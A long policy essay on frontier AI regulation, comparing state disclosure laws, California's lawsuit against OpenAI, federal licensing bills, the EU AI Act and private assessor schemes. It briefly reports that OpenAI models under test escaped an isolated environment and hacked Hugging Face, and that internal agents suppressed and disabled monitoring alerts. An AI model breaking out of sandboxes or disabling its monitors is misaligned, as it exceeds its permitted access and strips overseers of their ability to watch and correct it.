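New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the version of the RAISE Act passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models posing certain risks. As a condition of signing it, Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the act close to SB 53. *The new frontier*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), calls this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other states copy California. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) consider the convergence more important than the remaining differences.

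The largest remaining difference is New York's office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office can issue regulations and must publish an annual report. California's emergency office has no comparable power to expand what developers must disclose, so most improvements there have to go through the legislature. New York also requires incident reports within 72 hours, but its act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

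Illinois's main addition is its annual independent audit, which starts in January 2028. The law sets competence and conflict-of-interest requirements for the auditor. The public gets a redacted summary, while the full report goes to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
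|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
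| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from January 2028 |

Lawyers disagree about when parts of the Illinois law take effect. The National Law Review says incident reporting starts in January 2028, but Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, says most provisions start in January 2027 and lists only the framework and audit rules as starting later.

The audit requirement was the most contested part of the Illinois bill. NPR Illinois' *AI security debate emerges as “one of the most important issues”* (2026) covered a House committee hearing where one opponent said the bill "requires companies to hire auditors who don't exist". This was a fair objection because no formal system yet certifies AI auditors, though the 2028 start date gives one some time to develop. Jeremy Kudon, who runs a coalition of start-ups, called the audits an expensive burden on companies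 with few or no lawyers. His objection was weaker because the requirement applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill, and that industry lobbyists had urged the states to form a "de facto" national standard. The companies' support may mean that the duties are sensible and affordable, or that they require little the companies weren't already doing. Both could be true, and legislators can't tell from a company's testimony which matters more.

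### The first big case

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. In July, OpenAI models under test had broken out of a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Bonta opened an investigation, and in October the California Department of Justice announced a subpoena for more information about OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

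The lawsuit relies heavily on OpenAI's own statements. Bonta argues that the company's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

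Supporters of disclosure can cite California's lawsuit against OpenAI as an example, since public statements gave a prosecutor claims to check against events. But according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the suit alleges public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, neither of which is specific to AI. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for civil penalties, though it doesn't stop prosecutors from also using other laws.

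The case also shows a drawback of relying on prosecutors. A company that reports its models' bad behaviour in detail gives the state material it can use in a lawsuit, so its lawyers may advise it to say less next time. Mandatory reporting limits the temptation to withhold details, but only where the law specifies what a report must contain.

### The weak framework that nobody breaks

The biggest gap in SB 53 is that it sets no minimum for what a framework must promise. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that a company could comply perfectly while in effect saying it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they are important. A company that had made a serious commitment could drop it by publishing an update. Even a company that found a substantial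 catastrophic risk in a model already on sale would have no duty under the statute to reduce it, unless its own framework said so.

This gives developers an incentive to promise less. One company might commit to four weeks of outside testing before every release, while another says only that it will "consider relevant evidence". If each tests its next model for three weeks, the first has broken the law and the second hasn't, though the public got the same protection from both. Lawyers who see this will tell the first company to rewrite its framework.

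Audits of the Illinois kind don't solve this problem, because they check whether a company did what it promised, and a company that promises little will pass easily. Audits do help with Americans for Responsible Innovation's other main complaint, that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group quotes the California Report, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and gave the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting what the public understood. SB 53 adopted the report's advice on publication more fully than its advice on verification.

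Defenders of disclosure reply that the public can at least see a weak framework. Before these laws, a developer could publish nothing, and nobody could say exactly what it had failed to do. Now researchers can compare the frameworks, and customers, journalists and legislators can ask why one company tests for something that another ignores. A company that weakens a commitment must publicly explain why, which may embarrass it.

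That reply works better for promises than for results. Outsiders can read a framework and the developer's own summary of its tests, but in California they can't read incident reports or assessments of internal use, which are exempt from the public records law. They can spot a vague promise but often can't tell whether a detailed one is working. And embarrassment matters only to a company whose customers or investors care.

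The other reply is that disclosure is a first step and later laws will add stricter requirements. Some evidence supports this. Illinois added audits within a year of SB 53. California has since enacted SB 813, a framework for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405, a registry for AI auditors. On November 18, 2026, Newsom released recommendations that would go much further, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

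These are still recommendations, and New York went in the other direction when its governor weakened a stricter bill to California's level. It is also unclear how much the filings influenced politicians. The governor's announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited outside platforms, and OpenAI had announced the most famous of them itself. The evidence that moved politicians seems to have come at least partly from dramatic events that would have reached the news without SB 53. Ziosi still defends the law as a critical first step, but says California must strengthen independent assessment and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

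In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress adopt the three states' laws as federal law and then stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. This could make the laws harder to tighten. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could fix a weak definition fairly quickly, whereas Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree on the need. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore argues that a federal version must let an agency update which developers the law covers, what their frameworks contain and which incidents they report. If the agency lacks that power, a law that its supporters defend as a first step could become the national limit.

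## The case for a public regulator that can refuse release

A prosecutor usually acts after something has gone wrong. For most products that is soon enough, because a court can make the company pay the people it injured, and the prospect of paying makes companies more careful. People who want a public regulator for frontier AI think this approach fails for catastrophes, because money can't compensate the dead and no company has enough to cover harm on a national scale.

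Suppose a company worth $500 billion is about to release a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is only $500 million. If it expects $2 billion in profit from the release, it gains by going ahead, even if the courts would hold it liable for all the damage. A larger fine wouldn't change this, since a bankrupt company couldn't pay it. An agency's power to examine the model first and refuse its release doesn't depend on what the company can pay.

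Competition also makes companies less cautious. If one developer spends three extra months on testing and its rivals don't, it loses customers without making the world much safer. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, called this a collective action problem in October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A rule that binds every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of testing longer.

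AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four. In September 2026 he and the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, but it relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety auditors. MeriTalk reports that Trump called the administration's agreement with the industry "morally binding".

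That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the group that criticised SB 53 as too weak, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other organisations in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory independent audits and for safety standards that the government writes and can enforce. They argued that voluntary transparency will reach "only as far as tech companies will allow".

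### Why supervise instead of writing rules

Supporters of disclosure say nobody knows enough yet to write good safety rules. Many supporters of a regulator agree, and conclude that the law should give officials discretion. Wills, in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, examines this kind of oversight, in which government staff can collect information from companies and have considerable freedom to decide how to respond. Bank examiners, for example, read a bank's internal reports, question its managers and can press for changes before the bank has broken any rule.

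A fixed rule might require every developer to run a particular test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Once that test became too easy, the agency would have to amend the rule, whereas a supervisor could ask for a harder test the same week.

Wills recognises that supervisors hold real power, at times with limited accountability, and argues that governments should use supervision only where three conditions hold: no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim, the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve the aim. Wills concludes that supervision of frontier AI developers meets these conditions. The third is harder to accept than the first two, because even a supervisor with full access to a company needs some way to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and the science of testing is immature.

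In June 2026 Anthropic put forward a proposal modelled on aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and it can ground the aircraft later. In March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes had killed 346 people, and airlines in the United States couldn't use the plane for 20 months. So a regulator can keep a product of one of a country's most important companies out of use. But the FAA had also certified the plane, relying partly on Boeing's own employees to check it.

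Amodei gave more detail on November 30, 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes an outline in which companies would have to assess risks before they train an advanced model or use it internally. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with "employee-like access", and the government could block a model it judged unsafe. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

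A law can give a regulator the power to refuse release but set conditions that make the power almost useless. *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic was privately showing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, critics thought the bill's conditions for blocking a model were so demanding that officials would never meet them, and Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

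Asad Ramzanali and Anna Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency. They compare American technology policy to software that programmers have patched for decades but never rebuilt. Frontier AI depends on cloud computing, personal data and app stores, and Congress never passed adequate laws for any of those markets. They argue that a narrow safety law would be another patch, because no public body has the technical and legal capacity to administer it. Their agency would enforce competition and data protection rules as well as safety testing and transparency.

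The point about capacity is persuasive, but the case for a broad mandate is less so. An agency that also had to police data brokers and app stores would face more opposition in Congress and take longer to set up. A small office that oversees about five developers could start sooner, and Congress could add to its duties later.

### Export controls as a licence

The federal government has already held back frontier models without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026, the same month the White House issued its voluntary framework for model reviews, the Commerce Department cited national security risks and used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Both companies got the restrictions lifted within weeks through informal negotiations.

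Export controls let the department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals at home. Congress designed them to keep technology from adversaries, and officials have mostly applied them to goods such as advanced chips. But a frontier developer has customers in many countries and employs many foreign engineers, so a licence requirement for a model can disrupt almost everything the developer does with it.

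This gave officials something close to a power to license models, but Congress had never said which models need permission, what a company must prove or how long officials may take. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts most export-control decisions from the usual public consultation and court review. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this type of action "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or normal agency rules.

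The practice seems to have continued. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for federal law, says the Trump administration is regularly preventing frontier releases using unspecified criteria. If Congress rejects a licensing law, developers may still face licensing, but without published criteria or a right of appeal.

An informal settlement also gives other developers nothing to learn from. If the department had published a decision explaining which test result worried it and which safeguard resolved the problem, the next company could have added that safeguard before asking.

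### Three designs for the United States

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a full licensing regime and says it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would decide whether to approve a release, but independent verification organizations would do the testing.

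Licensing generally requires a developer to resolve doubts about a model's safety before releasing it. Suppose the tests of a new model are ambiguous, and experts disagree about whether it could help someone make a pathogen. The company could release the model under a disclosure law, but under a licensing law it would generally have to produce better evidence first. Because the science is unsettled, ambiguous results may be common, so who has to resolve the doubt could matter more than any particular safety standard.

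A check at release has a serious gap, though, because it doesn't cover models still in internal testing. The break-in at Hugging Face began inside an internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) recounts, so a regulator that could only refuse release would have had no chance to act.

The proposed SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary of Commerce block AI models that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, internally or externally. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, released an outline in November and a discussion draft dated December 2 (Targeted News Service carried the announcement).

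In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors make somewhat different arguments for the bill. Jacobs says that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Maloy stresses clear rules, an outside check on companies' work and letting states such as Utah set their own safeguards.

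The draft's most unusual power would let CAISI, the federal testing body, require a developer to specify and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to their development. CAISI could also require a set level of meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce than limits on capabilities. An inspector can check how many chips a training run used and for how long. Capability has no agreed unit, so a company told to improve its models by no more than a certain amount a year could dispute every measurement. But a cap on compute would become outdated, just as the compute thresholds in existing laws do.

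Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in March 2027, evaluators might not start work until September 2028. The Secretary could order an emergency halt to a model almost as soon as the Act passed, but during those 18 months the government would have to recognise the danger without evaluators inside the companies.

ARI's blueprint relies more on continuous examination than on a single decision before release. It would cover developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI in the past year. Unlike the state penalty clauses, it would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. Each developer would still write and publish its own safety framework, but the regulator would set minimum standards for its contents.

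Examiners would assess whether a company follows its framework and, separately, whether the framework is good enough, since a company can fully comply with a weak one. ARI would have the government do all the examining at first, because it sees no independent private market ready to do it. Accredited private verifiers could eventually help assess compliance, but only the government would judge whether a framework is good enough.

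One group of examiners would test the models, and a second would inspect the company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams on the largest banks. Each group can catch problems the other would miss. For example, testers can find that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, and inspectors can find that the company never ran a test it claimed to have run.

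ARI pays special attention to the automation of AI research. If models do more of the work of building their successors, capabilities could advance faster than any agency can update its standards, and with fewer people watching. ARI would therefore have developers file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. Both requirements are modeled on the filings that publicly traded companies send to the SEC.

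The quarterly report would include the share of computing that the company devotes to autonomous research and the share of the results that a human examines. A regulator might see the first figure rise from 20 to 60 percent in six months while the second falls from 50 to 10 percent. These changes would not prove that anything dangerous had happened, but together they would be a good reason to send in examiners. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements and missing records. A company would not be punished for correcting an honest mistake or truthfully reporting something embarrassing.

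For an urgent threat that the standards don't cover, senior officials could order a company to stop developing or using a model, or to recall it from customers. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If the government did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period. The court could uphold the order only if there was substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

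| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | ARI blueprint | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, early December 2026 | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft in the House | Advocacy proposal | Law, in effect |
| Who checks the models | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies | Government examiners, later with private verifiers | Developers, with AI Office evaluations where needed |
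| How the government can stop a model | By withholding approval | By blocking release or issuing an emergency order | By penalising breaches of standards or issuing an emergency order | By requiring restriction, withdrawal or recall |

Other proposals go further or require less. Representative Pramila Jayapal would require Congress itself to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and reapprove it every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that her framework doesn't define "AI company", so it isn't yet clear which businesses would need a charter. Senator Maria Cantwell wants federal standards and independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

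The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents within 15 days and would let the Department of Homeland Security then order a slowdown or shutdown. It has no approval step. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The bill might not have covered that breach, because its definitions exclude incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others.

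Any of these bills would need Republican support. Democrats won 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in November 2026, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is four votes short of ending a Senate filibuster and well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. The roundup also reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

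### How the European Union does it

The EU AI Act is the closest existing law to this position, although it doesn't require developers to get approval before release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The developer must also test the model, protect it from theft, report serious incidents and reduce any systemic risks, which are roughly large-scale threats to public health, safety, security or fundamental rights. The Commission's AI Office oversees compliance.

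The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025, supplies most of the detail. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories send the AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the European market. The report describes the company's tests and safeguards and explains why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable.

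A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version on time. The AI Office might therefore get its first full account of a model's risks three weeks after the public starts using it. Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

The code sets different deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved:

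- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company's control;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Unlike California's law, the code requires companies to report stolen weights even if nobody was hurt.

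The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents. If they don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and impose fines. Before ordering anything, it may open talks with the developer and make any promises the developer offers legally binding.

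Europe therefore has the access to developers' internal information that supporters of a regulator want, but the Commission has to find a reason to stop a model that may already have millions of users. It is also unclear how far the Act applies to models that a developer uses only internally, because its preamble exempts some of these uses but also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

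By early December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to show whether it would recall a popular American model, particularly if the US government objected.

### The cost of waiting

Every review delays good models along with bad ones. A model that finds flaws in software can help criminals, but it can also help hospitals and banks repair their systems, and a review delays those repairs. If the agency is short of staff, the delay could be long.

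If five developers each release four models a year and each review takes 90 days, the agency will have about five reviews under way at any time. With 20 specialists on each, it would need about 100 people, many of whom could earn far more at the companies they examine. A national government can afford that, but only if it can hire outside normal civil service pay scales. ARI suggests borrowing the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory.

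Congress dealt with a similar complaint in 1992 by having drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration, which uses them to hire reviewers and in return aims to finish its reviews by set dates. An AI agency could work the same way. The law would also have to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If companies could then release their models anyway, a short-staffed agency would approve dangerous ones by default, but if they had to keep waiting, officials could block a model by doing nothing.

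A regulator could approve a release with conditions instead of refusing it outright. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software first. A regulator could require the same arrangement, so that defenders would have access before a general release.

Another worry is that a different country will build powerful AI first. Common Dreams reports that Amodei, who supports a slowdown, still calls stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. This objection applies much more strongly to SAFE's limits on capability growth than to a licence required only at release. A company can keep researching while it waits for a licence, but SAFE's limits would slow the research itself, and the bill could not impose the same limits on a laboratory in China.

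But if a licence requirement makes releasing a model slow and difficult, companies have more reason to keep their best models to themselves and use them to build the next ones. The public would then know less about the frontier, and only the company could observe its most capable systems. SAFE and ARI's blueprint both extend their checks to internal use, and a licensing law that doesn't could make some risks worse.

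### The danger of discretion

Officials who can refuse a release can abuse that power. They might hold up a company whose chief executive criticised the president, or approve a model in return for an unrelated favour. Even honest officials may lean towards refusal, because the public would blame them for a disaster but would hardly notice if a useful model arrived six months late. The June episode supports these concerns, because it showed how little a company could rely on published standards when the government objected to a model.

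Supporters of a regulator can answer that the government was able to act in June because existing law gave it broad powers that Congress had written for something else. A statute could limit those powers by setting out criteria, deadlines and a right to go to court. ARI's 72-hour rule is an attempt at this, and its blueprint would also expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. But a new law would help only if it stopped officials from using export controls to get around it.

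Court review also has limits. Judges can easily check whether officials met a deadline or gave reasons, but it is much harder for them to decide whether a model might help someone make a weapon, especially when the evidence is secret and the experts disagree. Review will do little to prevent abuse if judges defer to the agency, but if they demand proof of imminent harm, the agency may be unable to act until it is too late. A licence helps because officials need only show that the company hasn't met a published standard, though someone must first write a standard precise enough to check.

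Where the regulator sits in government also matters. All the leading bills would put it in the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can fire at will. The department already has expertise through CAISI, but it also exists to promote American business, and it imposed the June restrictions. A regulator there would be under the same political control as the officials who acted in June, so much would depend on how tightly the statute defined its powers.

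Companies also object to the access that supervision requires. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, argued against an earlier federal bill, saying its audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Evaluators inside a company would see far more than an occasional auditor would. Their agency could end up with details of every leading developer's methods and every model's most dangerous weaknesses, making it an obvious target for foreign spies. Evaluators could reduce that risk by working on the company's own computers and taking away only their conclusions, but the agency would then have less evidence to show a court if the company challenged a refusal.

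## The case for licensed assessors or a supervised industry body

A public regulator has to hire people who understand frontier models, and most of those people can earn far more in the private sector. Some advocates therefore propose that private assessors, instead of officials, test the models and inspect the companies. A government agency would license the assessors, check their work and remove those who did it badly.

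Auditing of company accounts in the United States already works roughly this way. Private accounting firms, rather than the SEC, audit listed companies. Since 2002, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has inspected those firms and punished bad audits under the SEC's supervision. An agency that oversees a few assessors needs fewer specialists than one that tests every model. The assessors can also change their methods without waiting for a new regulation.

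The arrangement might also make political abuse harder, because a private assessor would have to sign a false report. This protection is limited because officials would still control the assessor's licence.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says both large developers and safety advocates favour third-party auditing. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that as models become more powerful, it gets harder to understand why they do what they do. That is a good reason to want specialist assessors, although they will face the same difficulty.

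Using private assessors may also only partly solve the shortage of expertise. Most of the people who know how to train and test the largest models work for the developers, and the independent assessment industry is still small. Private assessors can pay more than the civil service, but they too must compete with developers that may offer shares worth millions.

Supporters disagree about whether several assessors should compete for the work or a single body should set rules for the whole industry.

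### A market in regulation

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the theory behind competing assessors in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what outcome it wants and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Each AI company must then hire one of these regulators. The regulators compete by finding cheaper or less intrusive ways to achieve the outcome, and the government can revoke the licence of any that fails to achieve it.

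Suppose the government wants a model to give out weapon instructions in no more than one in 100,000 attempts to get them. One private regulator might pay experts to attack the model by hand, while another might sell software that attacks it every night. Officials wouldn't need to choose between these methods as long as they could measure how often attacks succeeded.

Competition could also reward lenient regulators, because a company may prefer the one that scrutinises it least. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by holding private regulators responsible for outcomes. Fathom (2026), which campaigns for independent verification, similarly argues that the government should be able to revoke a verifier's licence when the verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

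Judging assessors by their records works best for harms that happen often. A careless assessor might approve 50 models over several years, each with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. There would be about a 95 percent chance that none of them did, and the assessor's record would then look as good as a careful competitor's. Officials would have to judge its methods instead, which would require much of the expertise they had hoped to leave to the private sector.

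### The original FRONTIER Act

Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored the first version of the FRONTIER Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Obernolte, 2026). The bill combines disclosure rules like California's with a market in licensed assessors. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security, who would receive developers' reports, license the assessors and write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. California's law has no such minimum, though the bill leaves open how demanding the federal one must be.

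A developer's duties would depend on its size, and a company in a higher tier would also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Large frontier developer | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; regularly summarise risks from internal use | Annual audit of compliance |
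| Very large frontier developer | Give assessors access to staff, systems and records; respond to their recommendations | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organization |

Registration would work much as it does in New York and Illinois, through a disclosure statement that contains no safety information. Large developers would renew it every year and pay a fee, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of those that had filed.

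The auditor would check each year whether a company had followed its own framework. Under the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the auditor must have technical competence but doesn't need a licence. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a redacted report that includes any material departures from its framework.

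A licensed independent verification organization has the harder job of judging whether the framework, and everything else the company does about catastrophic risk, is good enough. To get a licence, the organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its tests, its staff and how it will keep its methods up to date. Assessors could use different tests. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if new technology made an assessor's methods obsolete.

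Under the bill, risk mitigation is good enough if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion of benefits and has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes. If the true chance is one in 400, the expected damage is $25 billion and the model fails. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities well enough to tell these cases apart, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

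The assessor must report at least every six months. It sends each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company has no formal chance to soften it first. The company then has 14 days to say how it will respond to any recommendations, and the assessor has another seven days to judge whether that response is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must send the Under Secretary a summary with the assessor's opinion and publish a redacted version of the report.

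The assessor also has to act between reports. If it concludes that a new capability invalidates an earlier favourable finding, it must say so within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. These duties also cover models that a company uses only internally.

But the assessor can't stop a release. The bill would fine a company for failing to answer recommendations or for answering them dishonestly, but it has no express penalty for openly declining to follow a recommendation and releasing the model anyway. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory, so they might close this gap later. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more tools for making companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

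If a catastrophe were imminent, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

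The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says these orders would be the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would limit the informal licensing that began with export controls in June, though officials might still get around it by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

### What the revised version changed

The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, 2026. That version would instead set a federal minimum. It would override weaker state laws but preserve those that protect the public more, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan had not published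 the full text when that article appeared on November 29.

Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill still relies on independent verification organizations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although he and Trahan are still talking. The change makes the bill much less appealing to an industry that wants a single national rulebook. A developer could have to satisfy a federal assessor that its safeguards are adequate and an Illinois auditor that it followed them.

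OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would instead have CAISI, the government's testing body, evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). So OpenAI's plan and the original FRONTIER Act differ over who would examine the models, but both would ordinarily let the company decide whether to release them.

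### One body for the whole industry

The alternative to competing assessors is a single self-regulatory organization, which the industry funds and a public agency supervises. Developers couldn't shop around for a lenient assessor, though they might try to make the organization itself lenient.

The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to it. FINRA writes rules on matters such as what brokers may recommend to customers, and the SEC must approve most of these rules. FINRA's staff examine firms, monitor trading and bring disciplinary cases. They can fine a firm or bar a broker from the industry, subject to appeal to the SEC.

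FINRA doesn't have to follow government pay scales. Its chief executive has earned more than $2 million a year, many times the salary of the SEC's chair. An AI body with the same freedom could offer researchers higher pay than CAISI can.

FINRA's record is mixed. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his fraud, and Madoff had once sat on the predecessor's board. But the SEC also missed the fraud, despite detailed tips, so the case is weak evidence that a purely public regulator would have done better.

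American courts also limit the power of private bodies. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. A public agency would probably also have to review an AI body's decision to shut a developer out of the market, and would need staff who understood the decision.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) does a similar job for the electricity grid. It began as a voluntary organisation after a blackout in 1965. In 2003 another blackout cut off power to about 50 million people, and two years later Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards. NERC now writes them under the supervision of FERC, the agency that also collects electricity sellers' filings.

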